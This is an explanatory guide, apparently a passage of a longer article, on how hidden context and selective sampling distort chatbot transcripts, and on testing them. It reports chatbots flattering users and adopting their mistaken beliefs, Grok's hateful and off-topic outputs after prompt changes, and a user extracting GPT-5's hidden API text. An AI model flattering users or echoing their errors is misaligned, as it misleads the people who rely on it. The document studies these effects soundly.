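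A screenshot of an empty custom instructions box is weak evidence that an older reply was written without instructions, since users can edit or delete them at any time. The account export is a better place to look because it includes custom instructions, and OpenAI says that earlier versions remain in the user's chat history after a change.

### What memory adds

Users don't write most of what memory contains, so even an honest poster may not know what it added to a chat. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the app can draw on past chats, short saved notes about the user, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It uses whatever seems relevant to the current request, so two questions from one account can bring in different material. The settings include a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it omits some details.

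When a reply has used personal information, a list called Sources may appear below it, naming items such as an old chat or an email. Only the poster can check this list, because shared links leave it out. A relevant item on the list is worth investigating. But OpenAI warns that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response", so an empty list doesn't rule out memory. A chat history with no relevant chats doesn't rule it out either, because a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from.

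Google's Gemini can use past chats and, if the user opts in, material from Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube. Users can turn this off for a single chat, but Gemini can still use anything already in that chat. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Gemini occasionally displays the label for saved information by mistake, so the label can appear on a reply that didn't use any. X may pass a user's public profile, posts and engagement to xAI to personalize Grok's replies, so a reply could reflect years of posts that the user never mentioned in the chat.

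Donated data give some idea of what ChatGPT saves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined data that 80 regular users had obtained under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of these users. Only 84 of the memories (4 per cent) followed an explicit request, and ChatGPT had saved the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests worded differently, but probably too few to change the overall result.

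About 28 per cent of the memories contained personal data, such as a name, and 7 per cent contained data in categories the law specially protects, most often health. Of the 65 users, 35 had at least one memory containing such protected data. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time.

Psychological information appeared in 52 per cent of the memories. Dash and colleagues cite a note that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". A chatbot with that note in its context could bring up fear although nobody had mentioned it in the visible chat. The user may not recognize the source, because about one memory in six was not directly grounded in what the user had written.

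Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined a larger set of 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6 per cent. About 65 per cent recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass done in a few hours with AI tools, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the broad agreement with Dash and colleagues.

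Both studies focused mainly on privacy, but a memory that is harmless to privacy may still matter to someone judging a transcript. For example, a note that a user likes blunt answers reveals little about the user, but it could help explain a rude reply.

A poster can use Dash and colleagues' method. ChatGPT saved these memories through an internal tool called "bio", and the export recorded each use of the tool along with the message that triggered it. The poster can search the export for these entries to see which memories already existed when the strange reply appeared. This works for individual saved notes, but ChatGPT's newer memory system keeps a broader summary that it updates continually, and an export may not show what the summary contained on a particular day.

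### Custom bots, files and search results

A user may also have been talking to a customized version of the chatbot. Google calls its version a Gem, which is Gemini with instructions written by the Gem's creator. A shared chat shows the Gem's name, but the sharer chooses whether to include the instructions. If they are missing, a reader can ask for access to the Gem. Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps* says that anyone with permission to view a Gem can read its instructions and uploaded files. These may have changed since the chatbot replied, because people with editing rights can alter them.

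The poster can recover files more easily than the app's memory, because they usually chose the files themselves. But a reader may not know that a file existed. Someone could upload a short story about a frightened robot, ask Claude to continue it in the first person, and share a link that shows only the request and the frightened reply. The same problem can arise without an upload when the chatbot fetches an email or a document from a connected app.

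Search results can also shape a reply. In July 2025 xAI explained that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet because it had none. The search found a viral meme about the earlier "MechaHitler" episode, and Grok gave "MechaHitler" as its surname. A screenshot showing only the question and answer would have looked like strong evidence that the model had adopted the name without outside influence. Grok 4 also searched for the views of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, when people asked for its opinion, and Willison reported one such search for Musk's posts about Israel and Gaza. xAI responded to both problems by adding lines to the system prompt, so anyone who asked the same questions afterwards was testing the model with a different prompt.

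Chat apps often show the user which websites they consulted, but rarely the full text that reached the model. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may also use details from memory, such as where the user lives, to write a search query. The model can therefore receive different search results for two people who type the same question, and the chat may not show either set of results.

Companies can also add context for safety reasons. In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT may use what OpenAI describes as limited safety-relevant context, even if the user has turned memory off or is using a temporary chat. OpenAI's help page on memory describes no way for the user to inspect this context. A temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option, which excludes memories and custom instructions, is still the ChatGPT setting that adds the least context for an ordinary user. But the user has to choose that option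 before the chat starts, so it can't help recover the context of an existing reply.

### What share links include and omit

The table shows what the companies' help pages disclose about links to ordinary chats from personal accounts.

| App | What a link can show | What a link omits | What the help pages do not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The chat up to the moment of sharing, or one response; supported images and uploaded files | Custom instructions and the list of memory sources | Project and custom-bot instructions |
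| Claude | All messages up to the moment of sharing; artifacts, which are documents or small programs Claude made in the chat | Attached files and raw data from connected tools | Memory, personal preferences and project instructions |
| Gemini | One prompt and its response, or the whole chat; uploaded images; the name of a Gem | A Gem's instructions, unless the sharer includes them | Memory and personal instructions |
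| Grok | The shared conversation | Not documented | Memory, instructions, files and search results |

In ChatGPT, the share button at the top of a chat creates a link to the whole conversation so far, while the one under a reply creates a link to that reply alone, according to OpenAI. A reader who receives a link to one reply can ask the poster for another made from the top of the chat. Google lets Gemini users share one prompt with its response, which keeps the question with the answer but leaves out everything before them.

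A shared Claude link includes every message up to the moment of sharing, so the visible turns should be complete. But according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*, the link hides the raw data that Claude retrieved through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting chatbots to other software. Claude's own text stays visible, including anything it copied from that data, so a reader may see Claude quote an email without seeing the email itself.

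xAI (2025) explains how to create and revoke a Grok share link, and xAI's *FAQ*, last updated in July 2026, recommends including one in a bug report, but neither lists what the link leaves out. When a company doesn't document this, a reader can test it by saving a distinctive instruction in their own account, sharing a chat and opening the link while logged out. If the instruction doesn't appear, the poster's link wouldn't have shown one either, provided the company hasn't changed the feature in the meantime.

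### Hidden text in the API

A developer's log usually contains much more of the context than a share link does, but even a log may be incomplete. On 15 August 2025 Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's API, without a system prompt of his own, and it replied with the correct date. A model can't know today's date from its training, so something had added it to the context. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden text.

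Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appeared to be the rest of the hidden text. The text included a notice that the model was running through an API, and it set the default wordiness of answers to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm this directly, but he got a value of about 3 when he asked GPT-5 about the setting. He thought the extracted text was probably accurate and wanted OpenAI to document it.

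A log of what the developer sent would have contained none of this. If someone publishes an API transcript and reports "no system prompt", we should take that to mean that the developer didn't supply one. The GPT-5 text mostly concerned the date and the length of answers, so it is unlikely to explain a dramatic reply, but other models may receive different additions.

### Donated transcripts without their settings

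Researchers who collect real conversations often lack the hidden context too. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots respond to people who disclose distress or other vulnerable feelings. Users of the companion services Replika and Character.AI had donated 553 transcripts. The researchers kept 145 after removing very short conversations and role-play unconnected with the user's real life. The transcripts recorded what the user and the chatbot wrote, but not how the user or the company had configured the chatbot.

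This was a particular problem for Character.AI, where users talk to characters that users have created. Chu and colleagues estimated how likely each service was to respond with advice, sympathy, questions and so on. Character.AI showed no dominant style, which they think probably came from combining many different characters. If one character always comforted people and another always gave advice, the combined data would suggest a chatbot that did each about half the time, although neither character behaved like that.

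Chu and colleagues also had 386 transcripts from a study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 over four weeks. In this case, they knew that the chatbot had a minimal system prompt and memory that carried over between sessions. But the two collections differed in their users and how researchers had gathered them, as well as in their chatbots. They therefore treat the differences they found as differences between datasets and settings of use, not simply between the companies' products. Someone comparing two screenshots from different apps has even less information.

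### Missing turns in Raine v. OpenAI

Earlier turns are the easiest part of the context for a person to leave out, and one lawsuit has led to a dispute over missing context. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Their complaint quoted from his chats, and OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that these were "selective portions of his chats that require more context". OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, citing their sensitivity, so the public could not read them.

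OpenAI argued in its court filing that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused the teenager's death. According to Carrier Management (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also cited his statements in the chats that he had had significant risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT.

According to a December 2025 article that Currier quotes, the family's lawyers went beyond the excerpts in the complaint and gave the Washington Post an analysis of the account, which its reporters used to trace how the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT developed. That month, OpenAI reported that the family wanted to keep only a selected part of the transcripts under seal. OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what should become public.

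Both sides may have described the chats accurately. However often ChatGPT recommended help elsewhere in the chats, it still wrote the quoted replies if they are genuine. The referrals matter more to a claim about how ChatGPT usually responded to him, but OpenAI's figure is also a selection from the record. More than 100 referrals would be a large share of 300 replies but a small share of 20,000, and the figure doesn't show whether the referrals came near the passages in the complaint. Neither excerpts nor a count of referrals can settle whether the chats caused the death.

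Without the full record, a reader could not check either side's selection. As of December 2025, neither this case nor similar ones brought by other families had gone to trial. OpenAI later reported that a court had grouped a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT in a single California proceeding.

### Recovering the context of the invented screenshot

In the invented example, the poster now sends a link to the whole chat. The chat opens with the request to proofread the poem, which is about a lighthouse, and nobody asks the chatbot to say anything about itself. The poster's custom instructions concern only spelling. But the link leaves out the list of sources under the reply, which includes a saved memory the poster had forgotten: "User is an illustrator who is afraid of being replaced by AI." The chatbot may have turned the user's fear into a remark about itself, or the similar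 wording may be a coincidence. To find out, the checker would have to ask for the same proofreading with and without that memory.

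## Testing whether hidden context caused the behavior

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. Shortly afterwards Simon Willison uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting picture had a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives, though he hadn't asked for a sign. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) quotes ChatGPT's explanation that the sign suited the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned the town before. A model's account of its own output can't establish which reason was real. Memory is the more likely cause, since ChatGPT later printed a summary of him that included his home town and his fondness for pelicans. He could have tested this by sending the same photo and request several times with memory on and several times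 with it off.

Memory also confounded an experiment. Willison had given ChatGPT an ambiguous photo of his neighborhood to see whether it could work out the location, then realized that it could already get his home town from his past chats. A correct guess could have come from the photo or from memory, so he had to run the experiment again.

Anyone judging a transcript has trouble telling whether the visible prompt or the hidden context caused the behavior, because the model received them together. Testing them separately can show which one the behavior depends on.

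### How much memory changes replies

Most of the controlled research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to ordinary use. In it, 38 US college students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, all adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

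Each model answered without context, and then with a student's real chats, a memory profile distilled from those chats, or unrelated machine-generated chats of the same length. The table shows the sycophancy rate without context and the change in percentage points with each type of context.

| Model | No context | Memory profile | Real chats | Unrelated chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 | +9 |
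| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 | No increase reported |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 | +5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 | +15 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change | No increase reported |

The large effects of the memory profiles are confounded because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. The figures for Llama 4 Scout are also shaky, because the researchers had to drop many contexts that made the model produce gibberish.

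*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used better controls, but its users were fictional. The team, at Meta, wrote 3,298 messages, each in the voice of a particular user and designed to draw unwarranted agreement, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate by about 1.5 points.

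That evidence suggests that extra text makes a model more agreeable only if the text is about a person. But in Jain and colleagues' study, unrelated chats made three of the five models more agreeable. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so a tester should check whether irrelevant text affects the model in question instead of assuming it doesn't.

The visible message can matter more than the profile. Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent of messages from users who seemed open to it. That 20-point gap is nearly three times the profile's average effect, so it makes sense to reread what the user typed before looking for a hidden cause.

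Personalization doesn't always increase agreement. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented user profiles and had another model compare each personalized reply with a generic one. If profiles made no difference, the personalized reply should come out ahead half the time. On moral dilemmas, it was more emotionally validating in 64 per cent of comparisons, but the models put no more or less blame on the user. In personal advice, it was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27 per cent, so the profiles made the models challenge users more. In debates, personalized replies were usually more open to the user's opinion. Neutral text in place of the profile had no such effect in the one model Kelley and Riedl tested this way. These percentages measure how consistent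 each change was, so even a high percentage could reflect a small change.

### Why an old conversation can't stand in for a memory

A tester without access to someone's saved memory may not be able to reproduce its effect by pasting the old conversation into a new request, as Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related multiple-choice question. The model received either the whole conversation or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

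On questions about moral choices, GPT-5.2 switched its answer in 5.7 per cent of cases when it had the whole conversation. With notes from the memory systems, it switched in 41.2 per cent (Mem0), 34.3 per cent (MemOS) and 18.1 per cent (Zep). On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1 per cent with the conversation to at most 3.7 per cent with notes. Mem0's notes on the moral questions averaged only 47 tokens, so a hidden note of a few dozen words can change an answer that would stay the same with the full conversation.

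The main reason seems to be that the notes tend to record the user's belief and leave out the assistant's correction. Mem0's rate hardly changed when the simulated assistant pushed back against the mistake, but it fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent when the user also admitted the error. In a further test on the moral questions, the rate rose from 12.6 to 21.4 per cent when the researchers supplied the same full conversation under the heading of stored memories.

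Pasting in the old chat can produce a false negative. A tester should instead restore the memory note word for word and present it as a memory.

None of these studies tested the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which Jain and colleagues note is not available through the API. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. The studies also did not examine what chatbots write about themselves. They make it plausible that a stored note could lead a chatbot to say it is afraid, but they do not show how often this would happen.

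### Changes to Grok's instructions

Some of the most vivid evidence that system prompts affect behavior comes from accidental changes to them. Grok's "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025 were a natural experiment, in which a change made for unrelated reasons let observers compare behavior before and after. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the change happened at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. An update restored a set of discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot.

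xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing one part at a time and checking whether the behavior goes away. It blamed three passages: the line about not being afraid to offend people, one that told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and one that told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the effect was that Grok reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech. The instructions and the thread worked together, so someone who sent Grok the same instructions with a polite question might have seen nothing wrong.

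The timing supports xAI's account, but other changes complicate the before-and-after comparison. xAI had added the published line about politically incorrect claims only over the 4 July weekend, as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). xAI also rebuilt the wider system after the outburst, so the later good behavior can't be attributed to removing the three passages alone. Only the ablations could isolate the effect of those passages, and xAI's statement gives no counts from them. xAI also had an interest in blaming a few old lines rather than its model. The dates still help someone checking a screenshot, because the discarded instructions can't explain a post Grok made on the morning of 7 July.

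In an earlier case, the system prompt seems more clearly to have been the cause. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May, according to The Decoder (2025). The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted in Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok’s “White Genocide” Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*. A single screenshot from that day would have looked like evidence that the model raised the topic without being instructed to.

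OpenAI's sycophancy episode shows how a change to the system prompt can make a real transcript look fake. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. Late on Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous model, which took about a day. If someone had posted a fawning reply on Saturday and a skeptic had tried the same message on Monday morning, the skeptic might have reached the same model with a different system prompt, got a sober answer, and wrongly called the post a fake.

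### What a published system prompt lets a reader check

After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI wanted the public to comment on every change. Anthropic was already publishing the prompts for its Claude apps. xAI and Anthropic were among the few companies that made their prompts public, out of the major AI companies checked at the time for the news report *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

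If the company has published the prompt, a reader can look for a line that might have produced the behavior. If the company keeps dated versions, the reader can find the one in use when the chat took place. The reader can also send the prompt to the model through the API with and without the suspicious line, which is the same kind of ablation that xAI ran.

An app's published instructions may not be the ones it used for the reply in question. Lines were missing from the instructions xAI published, two months after the company had promised openness. One partial check is to compare the published version with what the app prints when asked for its instructions.

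Even if the prompt contains no relevant line, the model itself may have caused the behavior. The Decoder reported in July 2025 that Grok 4 often looked up Elon Musk's opinions, although nothing in its official instructions told it to. xAI said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, which suggests that at least part of the cause was in the model itself.

### A ladder of conditions

To test a particular transcript, the poster or a cooperating reader can send identical messages and attachments under a series of conditions, each with less hidden context than the one before. Each condition needs repeated runs, because a difference between two single replies could easily be chance. Alternating between conditions on the same day is best, so that a change the company makes to the chatbot doesn't affect only some of them.

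| Condition | What it removes, compared with the row above | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Original account, new ordinary chat | Nothing (this is the starting point) | All the hidden context, though memory may have changed since |
| Same account, unpersonalized temporary chat | Memory, custom instructions and plugins | The company's prompt and safety-related notes about the user |
| Fresh account, unpersonalized temporary chat | Anything tied to the old account | The company's prompt and other text the app adds |
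| API with the published system prompt | Unpublished text and tools in the app | The published prompt and text the company adds to API requests |
| API with no system prompt | The published prompt | Text the company adds to API requests |

If memory is on, the account may now hold notes about the strange chat, and perhaps about the user's later questions to the chatbot about what it had meant. If the behavior recurs on that account, those notes could be the cause, rather than whatever caused it the first time. Archiving the chat may not prevent this. OpenAI now lists archived chats among the places where remembered information may remain, although Willison concluded in 2025 that archiving a chat would keep it from influencing new ones. The poster should copy the memory summary and the custom instructions before testing or deleting anything.

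An unpersonalized temporary chat removes several layers of hidden context at once. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, it also doesn't create memories, so one test doesn't affect the next. Saving the chat turns it into a regular chat that memory can draw on. Testers can avoid this by copying the replies out instead.

The label "temporary" on an older transcript is weaker evidence that the chat had no hidden context. OpenAI's *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app* states that these chats still follow custom instructions, which conflicts with the description of the unpersonalized option. A tester can check whether custom instructions apply by saving one such as "end every reply with the word tangerine" and seeing whether the word appears in a temporary chat.

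If the behavior disappears in an unpersonalized chat, memory, custom instructions or plugins probably caused it, though the comparison doesn't show which. If it persists there but disappears on a new account, something else tied to the old account may be responsible, such as a product trial. OpenAI tests new versions on small groups of users before a release.

ChatGPT may also use hidden safety-related context, even in a temporary chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier chats that ChatGPT uses in rare cases involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. In OpenAI's own tests, designed around difficult cases, the notes and related training improved safe responses across conversations by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. In everyday chats, users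 had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and without them. The notes are therefore unlikely to explain an odd remark about a poem, but they could well explain why ChatGPT answered one distressed user more carefully than another who typed the same words. A tester can exclude them only by using a different account.

Moving from the app to the API removes the app's search results and tools along with any unpublished instructions, and it may also change the model version or sampling settings. If the behavior stops at this step, the unpublished instructions are only one possible cause. The last comparison, between the API with the published prompt and the API without one, is much easier to interpret because the tester controls the only difference. If the behavior persists without a system prompt, it doesn't depend on the app's hidden context, and the visible conversation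 and the model are probably enough to explain it.

### Restoring one layer at a time

Removing layers shows what the behavior needs, but it can give a confusing answer when two layers work together. Suppose that a remark appears in 30 per cent of replies with both the system prompt and a certain memory, in 1 per cent with the prompt alone, in 2 per cent with the memory alone, and never with neither. These figures are made up. Removing the memory cuts the rate by 29 points and removing the prompt cuts it by 28, so each seems to account for nearly all of the effect. The part that depends on the combination is

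P(both) − P(prompt only) − P(memory only) + P(neither) = 30 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 27 points

To find out which layers of context are sufficient to cause the behavior, the tester has to start from the API without a system prompt and add each layer separately: the published prompt, then the custom instructions, then the memory note. The tester then tries the combinations that look promising. If the behavior returns with only one layer present, that layer is sufficient to cause it under those conditions.

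It helps to include a decoy, such as a note of similar length about a different user or neutral, impersonal text. Both are based on controls that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used. If the decoy produces the behavior as often as the real note does, the real note's content wasn't the cause.

A more precise test changes a single detail of the hidden context. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI varied the user's name, which ChatGPT often stores in memory. They sent the same requests under names associated with different genders and races, and checked whether the replies differed in ways that matched harmful stereotypes. For gender, they found such differences in fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs of replies to randomly chosen English requests. The differences were more common when users asked for a story, exceeding 2 per cent for the older GPT-3.5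 Turbo.

Eloundou and colleagues had to allow for coincidence. Suppose a request for "ECE" projects gets ideas about early childhood education half the time and about electrical engineering the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of all pairs, the woman will then get the education reply and the man the engineering reply by chance. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the pairs in which the woman got the engineering reply and the man the education reply. Someone who posts two screenshots side by side, one from each account, hasn't made this correction, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

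The effect of the name could also depend on trivial details of the request's wording. In one example, ChatGPT tended to suggest different kinds of projects for two names when the user asked for "5" projects, but not when the user asked for "some". A tester who tidies up the original wording may therefore remove the effect being tested.

Eloundou and colleagues used only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else next. For a longer transcript, the tester can keep the earlier turns as recorded and generate only the disputed reply. This shows how the hidden context affected that reply, but not how it affected the earlier turns.

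Outsiders can reproduce some parts of the hidden context more faithfully than others. Eloundou and colleagues published the system prompts needed to imitate ChatGPT with any custom instructions through the API. Memory is harder to copy, because the company decides what to extract from past chats and how to present it to the model. If a tester pastes in a memory note and gets the behavior, that is good evidence that the note can cause it. If the behavior doesn't appear, the tester may have presented the note differently from the app.

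### Testing the memory in the invented screenshot

In the invented example, the poster agrees to test the saved memory "User is an illustrator who is afraid of being replaced by AI." After deleting the chat in the screenshot, the poster sends the lighthouse poem ten times from the original account, and three replies include a remark about the chatbot's fear of being replaced. None of the replies in ten unpersonalized temporary chats do. If memory and instructions made no difference, all three remarks would still come from the personalized chats about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that they matter. A reader then sends the poem through the API with the company's published prompt and the memory note, and gets the remark again. When the reader changes the note to "User is an illustrator who is afraid of flying", one reply ends with the chatbot saying it has never liked airplanes.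 The chatbot seems to be attributing the user's fears to itself, which is a strange fault but a different one from a hidden fear of being replaced.

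## Estimating how many attempts the poster made

Because a chatbot's replies are partly random, a person can keep asking until it gives a strange one. The screenshot looks the same whether it took one try or 300. Even a genuine screenshot with all the hidden context disclosed can give a badly wrong idea of how the chatbot usually behaves.

### How one person selects

A try is any reply the poster could have chosen to show. People collect tries in at least five ways, often without thinking of it as selection:

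- They regenerate the reply to the same message. Some apps number the alternatives, so a small "4/6" may be visible under the reply if the poster hasn't cropped it out.
- They reword the question and ask again, often in a new chat.
- They steer over many turns, following up the replies that lean the way they want and changing the subject after the others.
- They branch, which means getting several replies at one point, continuing from the best one and repeating this further on.
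- They cut a few lines out of a long conversation. If a remark turns up in 1 per cent of replies, a conversation with 200 replies has an 87 per cent chance of containing it, so "I only had one conversation" can be true and still describe 200 tries.

Rewording is the hardest to detect because the final chat doesn't show how many wordings came before, and the poster may not remember. It also makes it easy to mislead readers without lying. Suppose one wording in 20 produces a remark about fear 60 per cent of the time, and the other 19 never do. Someone who tries 40 wordings once each has a 70 per cent chance of seeing the remark. They can then paste the successful wording into a new chat, probably get the remark again, and truthfully report that it appeared on the first try. A reader who repeats that wording will usually see it too. Neither test will show that most ways of asking the question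 don't produce the remark.

Software can also select among replies before the user sees any. Inframethodology's *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?* lists the settings a blogger used with GPT-3 as a writing aid, including "Best of: 18". With that setting, OpenAI's service generated 18 completions and returned only the one the model rated most probable. This would tend to remove strange replies, so we need to know how the reply was chosen as well as how many were generated.

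### The chance of at least one hit

Call a reply that shows the behavior a hit, and let p be the probability that any one try is a hit. A single try misses with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all N of them miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one hit in N tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Rate of the behavior | Tries for a 50% chance of a hit | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
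| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

If a rare behavior has probability p on each try, a poster needs roughly 0.7/p tries for an even chance of seeing it at least once, and 3/p for a 95 per cent chance. For a behavior that appears 1 per cent of the time, 3/p is 300 tries. When janus was using AI Dungeon in 2020, each retry took about 15 seconds, so 300 tries would have taken an hour and a quarter. A script can run them unattended.

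If the poster reworded the question between attempts, each attempt has its own probability of producing the posted behavior, and the chance that none of them produces it is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N). A reader can't calculate this without knowing the other wordings.

The formula also assumes that the poster decided in advance what would count as a hit. Someone looking for anything odd has many more ways to succeed. If there are 50 different remarks worth a screenshot, and each turns up independently in one reply in 1,000, then 14 replies give an even chance of finding at least one. The poster will mention only the remark that appeared, so a reader who goes by its rate alone will underestimate how likely the poster was to find something.

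The formula can also help to estimate an unknown number of tries. If later runs under the same conditions produce the reply 1 per cent of the time, a person would need 100 tries on average to get it once. A poster's claim to have asked only once could be true, since somebody among a chatbot's millions of users will get the reply on the first try, but it deserves a follow-up question.

### How selection drains evidence

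Suppose we want to know whether a chatbot makes a certain remark in 5 per cent of replies or in 1 per cent. We can measure the strength of a transcript as evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the rate is 5 per cent, divided by its probability if the rate is 1 per cent. If the poster asked once and got the remark, the ratio is 0.05/0.01, or 5 to 1 in favor of the higher rate.

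Now suppose that the poster tried 40 times and shows us a hit, without telling us how many there were. All we have learned is that there was at least one, so the ratio is

(1 − 0.95^40) ÷ (1 − 0.99^40) = 0.871 ÷ 0.331 ≈ 2.6

With 300 tries it falls to about 1.05, because a hit was almost certain at either rate. The picture is therefore almost no help in telling the two rates apart.

Reporting the number of hits restores the information. With k hits in N tries, the ratio becomes

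5^k × (0.95 ÷ 0.99)^(N − k)

| What the poster reports | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 try, 1 hit | 5 to 1 for the 5% rate |
| 40 tries, at least 1 hit | 2.6 to 1 for the 5% rate |
| 40 tries, exactly 1 hit | Even |
| 40 tries, exactly 2 hits | 5.2 to 1 for the 5% rate |
| 300 tries, at least 1 hit | 1.05 to 1 for the 5% rate |
| 300 tries, exactly 3 hits | About 1,700 to 1 for the 1% rate |
| 300 tries, exactly 15 hits | About 240,000 to 1 for the 5% rate |

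The same screenshot could accompany any of the last three rows. A poster who made 300 tries has excellent evidence about the rate but leaves out nearly all of it by publishing only the best reply.

It doesn't matter if the poster stopped as soon as the remark appeared. "It took me 40 tries" is the same evidence about the rate as exactly one hit in 40, so a reader can learn as much about the rate from that sentence as from the full set of replies.

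Often the reader doesn't know N either, and a poster's apparent honesty is weaker evidence of a single attempt than one might expect. Suppose that half of the people who might post ask once, the other half ask 300 times, and everyone who gets a hit posts one. The probability that a person has a hit to post is 0.525 if the rate is 5 per cent and 0.480 if it is 1 per cent, so a posted picture favours the higher rate by only about 1.1 to 1. At either rate, the persistent half nearly always get a hit and the others rarely do, so persistent people supply at least 95 per cent of the pictures.

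It is therefore most useful to ask the poster how many replies they read, including replies to other wordings of the prompt, and how many of those showed the behavior. A rough answer is much better than none. The poster's chat history can support the answer, since it should include the unsuccessful chats, except any that the poster deleted or held in temporary mode.

### Screening ratios and bits

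Some early users of language models kept track of how much output they discarded. In 2020, the writer Gwern, who generated poetry with a succession of models, estimated how many samples one had to read to find one worth showing. Gwern's estimates of this number, the screening ratio, fell quickly as the models improved.

| Model | Samples read for each one shown | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that wrote one character at a time | Thousands | 10 or more |
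| Smallest GPT-2 | A few hundred | About 8 |
| Largest GPT-2 | 50 to 100 | 5.6 to 6.6 |
| GPT-3 | 3 to 5 | 1.6 to 2.3 |

These ratios are one person's impressions and depend on what that person considered a good poem. The GPT-3 ratio also leaves out the attempts Gwern made while looking for a prompt that worked. The ratios shouldn't be applied to current models, but they show how differently we should read two equally good poems if one was the best of 300 and the other the best of three.

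The last column gives the ratio in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of samples. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. Bits are convenient because they add up when a person selects repeatedly. They can also measure words the user typed into the model's text. If the model gave a word a probability of 1 in 64, inserting it counts as 6 bits, the same as picking one sample out of 64.

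A commenter on LessWrong proposed counting the user's choices in bits as the text is generated. The user divides the model's possible continuations into two equally probable halves, then either chooses a half, which adds one bit to the count, or flips a coin, which adds nothing. The total measures how far the user pushed the finished text away from what the model would have written alone.

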